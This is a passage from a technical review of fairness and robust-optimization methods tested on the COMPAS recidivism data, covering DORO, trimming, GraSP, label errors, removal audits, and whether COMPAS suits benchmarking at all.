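| CVaR | no | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| χ²-DRO | no | 54.9% | 47.7% |
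| Blind Pareto Fairness | no | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Intrinsic reweighting | no | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Minimax Pareto Fairness | yes | 66.4% | 63.9% |

CVaR and χ²-DRO do little better than random guessing. Li and colleagues argue that this is because CVaR with a small α learns from too few people in each step and χ²-DRO has to guard against too wide a range of weightings, not because of outliers. Their own method, intrinsic reweighting, gives more weight to people whose gradients (the directions in which they would move the model) agree with the average gradient of the worst-predicted people. It avoids the near-random performance without removing anyone from the data. This is further evidence that a group-blind method can work on COMPAS without cleaning the data first, but the comparison has no ERM baseline, so it doesn't show whether the method improves on ERM.

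A simulation could distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter would fit a well-calibrated model to the COMPAS data, then replace each person's label with a random draw from the model's probability, so that someone with a 30% chance of a new arrest is labeled as rearrested 30% of the time. By construction, the new dataset has no wrong labels. If CVaR is unstable on it and becomes stable after five rounds of deletion, the original experiment is not evidence of outliers. Training CVaR after every round, not only after the fifth, would also help. If unpredictability causes the instability, training should start to stabilize after about 400 deletions, when the error rate falls below 25%.

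### What the theorems guarantee

Zhai and colleagues assume that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of outliers and the rest from a clean source. They prove two upper bounds for DORO, and both depend on σ, the root mean square of the loss on clean data, which is never lower than the average loss. For ordinary models on COMPAS, the average log loss is roughly 0.6.

One theorem limits how far DORO can end up from the lowest possible CVaR on the clean data. For CVaR-DORO, the simplest version of the limit is:

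$$\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

With the COMPAS settings, the limit is 2σ, or at least 1.2, so the theorem allows DORO's CVaR to be 1.2 above the best possible value. A useless model that gives everybody a 50% chance of reoffending has a CVaR of only 0.693, so the guarantee is of no practical use here. The limit is tighter when ε is tiny. It is about 0.7σ with CelebA's settings of α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005.

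The other theorem concerns the worst group. Its average loss on clean data is at most three times the DORO loss, or at most the following, whichever is higher:

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

On COMPAS this second figure is 3σ, or about 1.8, again far above 0.693. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, also object that such bounds need a single σ that works for every model the training could produce. This is hard to satisfy with the log loss, because a confidently wrong model can have an arbitrarily high loss. They add that DORO does not protect against small errors spread over many records. The COMPAS age column has this kind of error, with ages two to three years too high for nearly everyone in the corrected file.

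The worst-group bound also requires α to be no larger than the smallest group's share of the data. Women are 19% of the two-year file and white defendants 34%, so at α = 0.5 the guarantee covers neither group. Under the weaker limit that still applies, the average loss for women could be up to 2.6 times CVaR, even without outliers. Lowering α to 0.19 would extend the guarantee to women but raise the bound to almost 8σ.

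Zhai and colleagues found the same on CelebA, where the best α for every method was far larger than the smallest group's share of about 0.8%. The theory therefore does not cover the settings that work in practice, so it cannot explain why they work.

### Why the data cannot identify the outliers

Another theorem in the same paper, which Zhai's thesis leaves out, is more useful for judging outlier removal. It gives a lower bound, an amount of error that no method can avoid. The proof describes a dataset that fits two opposite accounts of where it came from.

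In an example with 1,000 people, the aim is to choose whichever of two models has the lower CVaR on clean data at α = 0.2. Model A has a loss of 0 for 900 people and 2 for the other 100. Model B has a loss of 0.5 for everyone.

| What the 100 people are | CVaR of model A | CVaR of model B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real group that is hard to predict | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Outliers, absent from the clean data | 0 | 0.5 | A |

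If the 100 people are real, the worst-predicted 200 people under model A are those 100 and another 100 with no loss, so their average loss is 1.0. If the 100 are outliers, model A is perfect. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the data must choose the same model in both, and in one case its average loss will be 0.5 higher than it could have been. The theorem generalises this example and shows that DORO's error bound has the best possible dependence on ε.

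DORO handles the ambiguity by always treating the people with the highest loss as outliers. This is sensible if the experimenter knows that about a share ε of the data is corrupt. Without that knowledge, DORO can remove a small group that the model predicts badly, which is the group DRO is supposed to protect. At ε = 0.2, DORO ignores 20% of each batch. Women make up 19% of the file, so it could in principle leave out every woman. The theorem does not show that this happens, and the next section examines whom DORO removes in practice.

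### Using more than the size of the loss

Other methods use more than a single loss to try to separate bad records from hard groups. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains on high-loss examples without removing any. It argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from underrepresented groups have consistently high losses, so they are chosen for extra weight more reliably. When 10% or 20% of the labels in an image dataset were made wrong, the method still beat ordinary training and a version that gave extra weight to random examples.

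This signal is unlikely to help on COMPAS. A low-risk person who is arrested again will have a high loss in nearly every epoch, whether the arrest is real or belongs to a namesake. If a person with a wrong label has the same features as a person with a true but unusual outcome, their rows in the training data are identical, and no calculation on those rows can tell them apart, whether it uses the loss, its history or the gradient. Li and colleagues' variant for data with outliers, which deletes rows whose gradients are far from the rest, has the same limitation. Finding the wrong records requires information from outside the training data, such as the court files.

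A more promising approach is to reweight groups rather than individual examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reweights only groups that a simple rule can describe. Random errors follow no simple rule, so they cannot receive much weight, while a minority group with a recognisable feature still can. On two image datasets with random label errors added, the method had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than one that gives extra weight to every misclassified example. Without the added errors, the two methods performed about equally well.

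Such a method works without determining whether a person's record is wrong or merely surprising, because it gives neither kind extra weight unless it is concentrated in some describable group. This suits COMPAS better than trimming does, and it keeps every record in the training set. It may still not improve results, though. The linear adversary of Lahoti and colleagues works on a similar principle, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ordinary training, partly because a person's race and sex are hard to predict from the other columns.

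## Checking whom outlier removal takes out

Removing the people with the highest losses from the COMPAS training data takes out the largest shares of certain combinations of group and outcome, such as women with a new arrest. It is also little better than random deletion at finding records known to be in the file by mistake. Anyone who trims the data this way should therefore count how many people they removed from each combination before interpreting the results.

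### Who has the highest loss

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression on the 5,278 Black and white defendants in AIF360's version of COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute. They divided the defendants into four sets by sex and two-year recidivism label, and the smallest set had the highest average loss in every epoch. That set must be the women with a new arrest, because women make up only a fifth of the rows and are rearrested less often than men.

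These women can have high losses even if every record is correct. Suppose that 36% of women and 50% of men have a new arrest, and that the model's only input is a person's sex. Its best prediction for every woman is 36%, so a woman with a new arrest has a loss of −log 0.36, or 1.02. A woman without one has a loss of 0.45, and every man has a loss of 0.69. A rule that deletes the highest losses will start with the women who have a new arrest, and a model trained on the remaining people will predict an even lower rate for women. Real models also use age and criminal history, so losses overlap across the four combinations of sex and outcome, but women with a new arrest still tend to have the highest losses.

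Race has a similar effect. The COMPAS tool's own errors in the corrected file can serve as a rough substitute for high losses. The tool is wrong about nearly half of the white defendants with a new arrest and 45% of the Black defendants without one. It is wrong much less often about white defendants without a new arrest and Black defendants with one. Deleting everyone it gets wrong would lower the base rate among white defendants from 30.2% to 22.5% and raise it among Black defendants from 42.8% to 49.5%. The gap would grow from 12.6 to 27.0 points. Trimming normally removes only some of the misclassified people, so the actual change would be smaller.

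DORO probably has the same tendency, because it also ignores the people with the highest losses. Zhai and colleagues don't report which groups those people belong to on COMPAS.

### Trimming when some labels are wrong

Roh and colleagues tested a standard trimming method called iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM). It trains a model, keeps the people with the lowest losses, trains on those and repeats. If τ is the share of clean records, it looks for the subset *S* with the smallest total loss:

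$$\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\tau n\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

The training set had about 3,840 people, with 10% of the labels flipped, chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible. ITLM received the true value of τ, which is unknown for the real COMPAS data. The test set of about 1,056 people kept its original labels. In a second version, all the flipped labels belonged to one group.

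Their measure of equalized odds compares the share of people flagged in each combination of sex and outcome with the share flagged among everyone who had that outcome. The disparity is the largest difference. The parity measure does the same without dividing people by outcome. Both measures compare a group with the whole population, so their values are smaller than the usual gap between two groups. For women, a disparity of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 between women and men.

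| Method | Equalized odds | Parity | Equalized odds, one group flipped | Parity, one group flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.668 | 0.648 |
| ITLM | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.573 | 0.547 |
| FairBatch | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.059 |
| ITLM, then FairBatch | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.315 | 0.130 |
| ITLM, then a fairness penalty | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.436 | 0.094 |
| Roh and colleagues' method | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
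| FR-Train | 0.074 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.045 |

FairBatch changes how often each group appears in the training batches. FR-Train trains the model against two other models, one trained to detect unfairness and the other to detect bad labels.

In the first version, trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but raised the equalized-odds disparity from 0.123 to 0.145. The parity disparity hardly changed. Roh and colleagues repeated the comparison at several noise rates and report that trimming made both disparities worse while its accuracy gain grew.

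Trimming narrowed both disparities when the wrong labels were all in one group. In that case the errors create much of the unfairness, so removing even some of them helps. The results were also mixed on the other two datasets, a synthetic one and the Adult census data. Across the three datasets, two kinds of label flipping and two measures of disparity, trimming widened the disparity in five comparisons and narrowed it in seven. The experiments support the claim that trimming can make a model less fair, but not that it usually does.

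### Capping each group's share

Roh and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much of the kept sample can come from each set. Let *S*<sub>y</sub> be the people kept with outcome *y*. The number kept from group *z* with that outcome may not exceed a set share λ of them:

$$|S_{(y,z)}|\le\lambda_{(y,z)}\,|S_y|,\qquad \sum_z\lambda_{(y,z)}=1$$

If the caps among people with a new arrest are 80% for men and 20% for women, the limit on men stops the method from filling the sample with men and dropping most of the women. Each epoch has four steps:

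1. Sort everyone from the lowest loss to the highest.
2. Go down the list and keep each person unless that would break a cap or exceed the total τ*n*.
3. If a set has fewer people than its share, give each of them more weight to make up the difference.
4. After training on this sample, compare the losses of women and men with the same outcome, and slightly raise the share of whichever group has the higher loss.

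Finding the best sample under these limits is computationally hard, so the method uses the approximate answer from step 2. On COMPAS, removing the caps raised the equalized-odds disparity from 0.044 to 0.110, and removing the weights raised it to 0.152.

The accuracy figures make this success less impressive. A model that flags nobody classifies 53.0% of the 5,278 people correctly and has no disparity on either measure. The capped method reached 52.1% accuracy with equalized odds as the target and 54.4% with parity as the target. Trimming alone classified about six more people in the test set correctly than flagging nobody would.

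FR-Train did far better, with 62.0% accuracy in the equalized-odds experiment, but it had a validation set of about 380 people with correct labels. When Roh and colleagues flipped labels in the validation set too, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. The correct labels therefore raised accuracy by almost 12 points, much more than any method gained by selecting people according to their losses. This is a good reason to check a sample of COMPAS records by hand.

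A cap controls only how many people the method removes from each set. Among women with a new arrest, the method still removes those to whom the model gave the lowest probability of rearrest, so the model can still become overconfident. A cap by sex also doesn't prevent uneven removal by race.

### Telling rare groups from isolated outliers

GraSP (Gradient Space Partitioning), the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, tries to separate outliers from small groups that are hard to predict. It represents each person by a gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that person better. For a logistic regression that gives someone with features *x* a probability *p* of a new arrest, the gradient is:

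$$(p-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

Each person is represented by their features multiplied by the prediction error. People the model predicts well end up close to zero, while those it predicts badly keep most of their original position. A group that the model consistently gets wrong should form its own cluster, and an outlier should lie far from everyone else.

GraSP runs the clustering algorithm DBSCAN separately on the people with each outcome. DBSCAN builds clusters from points that have enough close neighbours and labels the rest as outliers. GraSP deletes the outliers, treats the clusters as groups and trains with group DRO. GraSP needs no information about race or sex.

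Zeng and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters match the true groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. GraSP scored 0.55 on COMPAS, while clustering the original features scored 0.30. Even 0.30 is surprisingly high, given how poorly Lahoti and colleagues could predict race and sex from the other columns. The inputs probably included race and sex. If so, the clustering partly recovered information it was given.

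The idea suits photographs better than arrest records. If a namesake's arrest is added to someone's otherwise ordinary record, that person will have almost the same gradient as the many similar people who really were arrested. With so many neighbours, the incorrect record will be kept by GraSP. A correctly recorded person with a very unusual age and criminal history may have no neighbours and be deleted. Zeng and colleagues do not report whom GraSP deleted from COMPAS, so it is unclear how often either error occurs.

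### GraSP's results on COMPAS

The comparison uses the twelve groups described earlier, which combine race, sex and the two-year label. The last column shows worst-group accuracy with settings chosen using the true groups in the validation data.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.06% | 67.92% | 47.06% |
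| CVaR-DORO | 47.06% | 68.01% | 43.87% |
| GraSP | 47.43% | 67.17% | 47.43% |
| FeaSP (GraSP on the original features) | 44.16% | 62.32% | 45.45% |
| George | 44.16% | 62.32% | 46.64% |
| EIIL | 5.88% | 60.46% | 5.88% |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 46.25% | 68.07% | 46.25% |

George and EIIL are two other methods that estimate groups and then train with group DRO.

GraSP ranks first, but its lead over ordinary training (ERM) could amount to one person. ERM's 47.06% equals 8/17 and EIIL's 5.88% equals 1/17, which suggests a worst group of 17 people or a multiple of 17, since no other group size below about 800 gives both percentages. Scaling ProPublica's filtered counts to the test set of about 1,443 people, and assuming that a little over a third of women have a new arrest, gives about 46 rearrested Black women, 40 white women and 12 women of other races. The worst group could therefore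 easily have 17, 34 or 51 people.

GraSP's worst-group accuracy of 47.43% is only possible in a group of at least 175 people. GraSP and ordinary training (ERM) may have different worst groups, or they may share one of 272 people, with 128 correct predictions for ERM and 129 for GraSP. If ERM's worst group has 272 people or fewer, one more correct prediction there would bring that group up to GraSP's figure. Overall, GraSP classified about 11 fewer people correctly than ERM.

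The other results look like noise too. Group DRO should benefit from having the true groups, yet it scored below ordinary training. Chance is a simpler explanation than the two Zeng and colleagues suggest, that the recorded groups may be noisy or that GraSP focuses on harder cases, because the margin of error is at least six points for any group of up to 250 people. Tuning DORO with the true validation groups lowered its worst-group accuracy by three points. Only EIIL's failure is clear, because its average accuracy also fell by more than seven points.

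Some of the published figures also need checking. George and FeaSP have identical results on COMPAS in the main comparison. GraSP has the same two accuracies, 67.98% and 90.04%, on a deliberately corrupted set of bird photographs and on CivilComments, which suggests a copying error because the datasets are unrelated.

### Does trimming find the known errors?

The 998 people who were screened too late provide a direct test of outlier removal. Their labels are correct, and a loss only measures how poorly the model predicts a label, so there is little reason to expect it to reveal this kind of error.

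Barenstein's counts confirm this, since the 998 have almost the same scores as the other people with a new arrest. Deleting all 2,498 people whom the COMPAS tool got wrong would remove 375 of the 998 and leave 623, while deleting the same number of people at random would remove about 346. The 998 make up 31% of people with a new arrest and a low score, almost exactly their share of all people with a new arrest. Filtering by screening date removes all 998 and nobody else.

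Bad name matches should be somewhat easier to find. If a bad match makes the label unrelated to the person's features, a model would be wrong about roughly half of these people, compared with 31% of the others. At ProPublica's estimated error rate of 3.75%, about 6% of the misclassified people would be bad matches, so deleting 1,000 misclassified people would remove about 60 bad matches and 940 good records. The share of bad matches may be even lower, because a bad match can also add the namesake's earlier offences to the person's record, which makes the label less surprising.

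The same problem appears when researchers know which labels are wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) deliberately mislabelled 20% of a set of skin-lesion images. In two of the rarer classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. One selection method discarded every correctly labelled image of one class early in training.

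*FairOD* (2020) points out that outlier detectors which ignore the labels look for rare examples, so they flag more members of a minority group as that group gets smaller. On COMPAS, such a detector would probably flag people with unusual records, whether or not the records are correct.

### Removing people to make a model fairer

Another approach is to choose people for removal by their effect on a fairness gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, estimate how each group's total loss would change if one person left the training data:

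$$\mathcal{I}_a(z)=\sum_{j\in a}\nabla\ell(z_j)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here *z* is the person considered for removal, *a* is a group, and *H* describes the curvature of the average loss. IFFair gives less weight to people whose removal should help the disadvantaged group more than the other group, and a weight of zero removes a person entirely.

On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, IFFair reduced a neural network's equalized-odds gap from 0.282 to 0.118, while accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.7%. The paper defines the gap as the average of the differences in the two error rates, but the reported values appear to be their sum, because an average of 0.282 would not fit the reported parity gap of 0.160. Leaving race out of the features reduced the gap to 0.184, so much of the improvement did not require reweighting anyone. The network's accuracy was well below the usual 67%.

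Other attempts have been less successful. *Ex-Ante Assessment of Discrimination in Dataset* (2022) removed people flagged as a high fairness risk from COMPAS and found no significant improvement. *Trusting Fair Data* (2024) warns that removing rows can guarantee a fairer training set, but not fairer predictions on the test set. The small size of COMPAS also makes improvement harder. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) partly attributes its weak COMPAS results to this, and reports a better result after enlarging the dataset by repeated sampling.

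A removal's effect on fairness is also a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed people from the Adult data one at a time and measured the effects on demographic parity and test loss. The correlation between the two was only −0.11. They recommend adjusting people's weights gradually, because deletion treats a borderline case the same as a very harmful one.

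*GFLC* (2025) proposes correcting suspect labels, which avoids losing rows but still requires identifying which labels are wrong. On COMPAS, this method could change the accurate record of an unlikely arrest to a false record of no arrest.

### A removal audit

The experimenter first applies the screening-date filter to remove errors that have a documented cause, then splits the remaining people into training, validation and test sets, and trims only the training set. Trimming the test set would make the results meaningless. For example, if a model correctly predicts the outcomes of 67% of the 2,165 people in the test set, deleting the fifth with the highest losses raises its accuracy to 84% without changing any prediction.

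The next step is to count the removed people by group and label together. The date filter shows why both matter:

| Set | In the two-year file | Removed by the date filter | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,901 | 557 | 29.3% |
| White, new arrest | 966 | 322 | 33.3% |
| Black, no new arrest | 1,795 | 0 | 0% |
| White, no new arrest | 1,488 | 0 | 0% |

The filter removes 15.1% of Black defendants and 13.1% of white defendants. The full table also shows that everyone it removes has a new arrest, which counts by race alone would miss. This imbalance is justified because the filter corrects a known selection error. If trimming by loss produces a similar imbalance, it needs a comparable justification.

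*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a defence that removes training examples to protect privacy, and counts the removals in each of four subgroups of a synthetic image dataset. The defence disproportionately removed examples from minority groups and reduced the model's performance on those groups. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues run common error detectors on five datasets and break down the flagged rows by sex, race and age. An experimenter can do the same with the rows that any cleaning step flags or removes in COMPAS.

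Random removal shows how much imbalance to expect by chance. If a method deletes *k* of *n* people, and a set makes up a share *q* of them, the expected number deleted from that set and its standard deviation are:

$$kq,\qquad \sqrt{k\,q(1-q)\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}}$$

Deleting 1,000 of 5,049 people at random would remove about 193 women on average, and usually between 171 and 215. A count outside that range means the method treats women and men differently.

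The experimenter should also train models after random removal, to see what losing that many rows does by itself. *DRoP* (2024), a study of how to shrink image datasets, uses two random baselines that would suit COMPAS:

- Delete the same total number of people at random. If the trimmed model is no better than this, there is no evidence that the losses identified harmful records.
- Delete the same number from each group-and-label set, but choose the people at random within each set. If this gives the same result as trimming, the benefit comes from changing the balance between the sets and not from finding bad records.

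Each baseline needs many random draws, and the resulting models should be tested on the same people as the trimmed model. The results should include accuracy, log loss and each group's error rates.

Finally, someone should check equally large samples of the removed and kept people against the court records. With 200 people in each sample, the check would probably detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 3.75%. If the removed records contain no more errors than the kept ones, the experimenter should put them back.

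## Deciding which claims COMPAS can support

A careful experiment on COMPAS can show that code works, check a mathematical result, compare two methods on a stated set of rows, or reveal faults in the COMPAS tool. It cannot show that a method helps disadvantaged groups in general, and it provides almost no evidence about whether using it would make courts fairer.

### The case against the benchmark

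Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example when they introduce a fairness method. They cite errors in the labels and attributes as one reason, but argue that the benchmark would be misleading even with perfect data, because a court's decision depends on much more than a prediction.

Studies that Bao and colleagues cite suggest that judges overrule risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often when the tool recommends detention. The effect on racial gaps in detention is not yet clear, but overrides could easily make decisions unfair even when the predictions are fair. Suppose a tool has the same false positive rate for both racial groups, wrongly flagging 30 of every 100 people who would have no new arrest. If judges release a third of the wrongly flagged white defendants but only a tenth of the wrongly flagged Black defendants,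 they will detain 20 of every 100 white defendants who would have had no new arrest and 27 of every 100 such Black defendants.

The effect of a risk score also depends on local rules. Kentucky automatically releases defendants with low scores. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores on another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, even though the tool's guidelines rule this out. The chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" person ranges from 10% to 42% across tools, so equalizing the share of people rated high-risk can mean very different things in different places.

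Researchers who ignore this context also make obvious mistakes. One of Bao's co-authors has several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because machine learning calls label 1 the "positive" class. A method meant to equalize access to this "benefit" instead distributes the risk of detention.

Bao and colleagues also worry that readers will mistake a technical result for advice on criminal justice. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) contains a result that could easily be misread this way. The paper finds the most accurate rule for flagging defendants under which flagged Black and white defendants have the same rearrest rate, and unflagged Black and white defendants do too. The rule flags Black defendants with scores of 5 or more but is partly random for white defendants, for whom the nearest simple cutoff is 6. The paper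 trains no model and states that the experiment only illustrates the method. A court that used this rule for detention would detain some Black defendants with scores at which it released white defendants.

mlr3fairness, the R package that includes COMPAS, tells users that using the data is "generally discouraged". Its documentation explains that the prediction task has little to do with what real risk tools are for, and that measurement errors differ between groups. The developers include the data to raise awareness of the problem, and add that many other fairness datasets have similar faults. But they also make the discouraged experiment very easy to run, since `tsk("compas")` loads the whole task.

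### Which replies succeed

Researchers usually defend using COMPAS on the grounds that it makes results comparable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites the statistician David Donoho, who credits the success of data science to open datasets, reproducible methods and competition on shared benchmarks. But the paper adds that systems for making decisions about people are often not developed this way, and that better benchmark scores may rarely lead to better results in practice.

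Zehlike and colleagues know the criticism but have a more specific reason for using COMPAS, which is that their method builds on the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who used it as their main example. They do not claim that courts should use such tools, and after seeing how poorly COMPAS predicts, they recommend abandoning it rather than making it fairer. Their reason for using the dataset is a good answer to the objection that the experiment has no purpose, because comparing a result with an earlier analysis requires the same data. It is a weaker defence of routine benchmarking, where results are often not comparable anyway because papers use different rows, features and even targets under the name COMPAS.

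The case for using the data to audit the COMPAS tool is stronger. Bao and colleagues criticize papers that propose methods, not studies of a particular risk tool. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), for example, tests whether recidivism scores predict rearrest better than they predict being under 25. If they do not, the tool may measure little more than youth. No other dataset could replace ProPublica's here, because the question is about the scores that Broward defendants received. The answer still depends on arrests, as the paper acknowledges.

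COMPAS is a poor test of whether a method can handle noise, because nobody can separate its wrong records from the merely surprising ones. This weakens a third defence of the dataset, that it is hard and noisy enough for good results on it to be meaningful. Fabris and colleagues note that using a familiar real dataset at least signals that researchers did not make up the data to suit their algorithm, which is an advantage over simulations.

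### Four claims, from safest to weakest

The safest claim is that code reproduces a known result. A new fairness package should get a false positive rate of 32.3% for the COMPAS tool on the two-year file, even though some of the labels are wrong. The dataset is also safe for checking mathematical identities, because they must hold for whatever labels the table contains. Bad records therefore could not invalidate Elzayn and Goldin's check of their accounting identity on COMPAS and three other datasets.

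COMPAS can also support the claim that one method beats another on a particular set of rows, if the difference is larger than the margin of error. The differences between the ordinary models in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, for example, are too small to support such a claim. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) follows good practice by repeating its experiment on 100 random splits and choosing its decision thresholds on people not used for training or testing.

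The wording of the claim matters as well. *CAFP* (2026) calls its method for adjusting a trained model's predictions the most effective "in this comparison". *The Pokémon Theorem* is more explicit, warning that its intervals are "conditional on the dataset" because its seeds only split the same rows again. Other authors could adopt that phrase.

One dataset cannot show that a method helps disadvantaged groups in general. *Bias Begins with Data* tested seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five splits each, for 5,440 models in all. The methods' ranking varied considerably, and none was consistently the best. Often a method changed the scores by no more than 0.01. Every method's effect depended partly on how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. In COMPAS, the other columns predict race and sex poorly,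 so a result there may not carry over to datasets where they predict the protected attribute well.

The COMPAS files do not contain the evidence needed to support a claim that a method would make courts fairer. Fabris and colleagues point out that the files do not clearly show whether a defendant was detained or released before trial. The files therefore cannot show what judges did with the scores or what they would have done with different ones. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Williams, Papp and Brayne which found that COMPAS reduced confinement overall but made racial disparities worse, effects that a table of predictions and arrests would not reveal.

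Cofone and Khern-am-nuai nevertheless draw conclusions for law and policy from COMPAS, supported by a second analysis of mortgage loans. They argue that fairness constraints do not cause the social harm that critics fear, because the accuracy lost is accuracy at predicting a biased outcome. They are right that if arrests misrepresent offending, a model that predicts arrests less accurately is not necessarily worse for public safety. But it could be worse, and the data cannot show whether it is, because they contain no better measure of offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves write in a footnote that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. COMPAS therefore cannot show whether fairness constraints cause this harm.

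Experiments with people can supply some of the missing evidence on how predictions affect decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on COMPAS records. They showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when they received balanced recommendations from an AI and a chart of its supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. Adding the chart made their decisions only slightly fairer than the recommendations alone did.

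This shows that the way a recommendation is presented can change decisions, but it is weak evidence about parole boards because the participants were not officials and a random number generator produced the bias figures. Daish and colleagues also copied each criminal history to profiles of other races and sexes, changing the name and age but keeping the recorded outcome. Age is one of the best predictors of rearrest, so the "correct" answers for the copied profiles are partly invented.

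### What the alternatives offer

*Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced Folktables, a Python package that builds prediction tasks from US census surveys. FairGround, the collection in *Bias Begins with Data*, loads and prepares 44 datasets in a standard way. Simulated data come from a formula that the experimenter chooses.

| | COMPAS | Folktables, income task | FairGround | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
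| Size | 6,216 people in the corrected file | about 1.6 million people nationwide | 118 to 3.2 million rows per dataset | any |
| Label | recorded arrest | survey answer about income | varies by dataset | known exactly |
| Groups | very few Asian and Native American defendants | large main groups, but some very small ones | 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute | any |
| Main weakness | arrests are not offences | artificial task | inherits the faults of its sources | depends on the assumptions |

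The main advantage of Folktables is its size. Narla tested models on 20,000 people from it, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.6 points for overall accuracy, against ±1.9 for 2,165 people from COMPAS. But even that test set had only five people in the Alaska Native category. The income task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and it covers people aged 16 or over who worked at least one hour a week and earned at least $100. According to *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), the $50,000 threshold was chosen so that the task could replace Adult. Fabris and colleagues see little social use in predicting income from such data, a weakness the task shares with Adult. People also tend to under-report their income in household surveys. Leakage is possible here too, and Narla had to leave out the ratio of family income to the poverty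 line because it contains the income to be predicted.

FairGround is the best choice for testing whether a method works across datasets. It also offers a collection of five scenarios, selected because fairness methods behave differently on them, which is more practical than running all 136. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. COMPAS is one of them, so a standard loader does not guarantee clean labels. Downloads can also fail, because the package fetches each dataset from its original source. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) left out eight of the 44 datasets, six because of their size and two because the downloads failed. Narla could not download one law school dataset and ended up using another twice under different headings.

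Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who use COMPAS only because reviewers expect real data. Unlike COMPAS, a simulation can show what happens when arrests and offences differ by a known amount. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend, and the police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 70% in the second. If a model predicts every offence correctly but is measured against arrests, the reoffenders who were not arrested count as false positives. Its false positive rate is then 40 / 640 = 6% in the first group and 120 / 720 = 17% in the second. A fairness method that closed this gap would make the model worse at predicting offences.

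Authors may simulate the same problem their method solves. Zehlike and colleagues generated 100,000 loan applicants in two groups, with scores that were systematically too high for one group and too low for the other. Their method corrects shifted scores, and one version raised accuracy on this data from 85.2% to 88.5%. On COMPAS, the changes were negligible. A fair simulation study should therefore include cases where the authors expect their method to fail.

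For most methods papers, a few FairGround datasets and a simulation with known label errors would be more informative than COMPAS. Authors who need COMPAS for comparison can add it and state its limits.

### A checklist, applied to one paper

Bao and colleagues recommend the Risk Assessment Guidelines for Evaluating Efficacy, a 50-item reporting guide for psychologists who evaluate risk tools, to machine learning researchers. That guide suits studies of the tool itself. The shorter list below is for papers that use COMPAS to test a method, and the last column applies the list to Narla's 2026 study of ThresholdOptimizer.

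| Check | What to look for | Narla |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Source file, filters, final count, and removal of people screened after 1 April 2014 | Partly. The count of 6,172 matches ProPublica's filters, which leave the late screenings in. |
| Label | "Arrest", not "crime", with the base rate and a test of label errors | No. The limitations section does not discuss arrests and offences. |
| Features | A full list, with no column that leaks the outcome | Unclear. The text explains feature choices for three other datasets, but not for COMPAS. |
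| Groups | The number of people in each group in the test set | Yes. A separate check leaves out groups of fewer than 30. |
| Uncertainty | Several splits, intervals, and paired tests between models | No. There is one split, and the best two models differ by about 15 people out of 1,235. |
| Tuning | Equal effort for every method, and no choices made on the test set | Mostly. All models use default settings, but the thresholds come from the data used to train the models. |
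| Baselines | A model that flags nobody, and an ordinary model with an adjusted threshold | No. Narla acknowledges that the second is missing. |
| Error rates | False positives, false negatives and share flagged for each group | No, only the largest gaps between groups. |
| Removed data | A count by group and label, compared with random removal | Not applicable. The method removes nobody. |
| Other data | Datasets from independent sources | Yes, seven sources including COMPAS. |
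| Code | Public code and fixed software versions | Yes. Narla reran everything from scratch and got the same values. |
| Claim | Limited to what the rows can show, with a statement about use in courts | Partly. Narla leaves legal questions open, but presents COMPAS as the "criminal justice" domain. |

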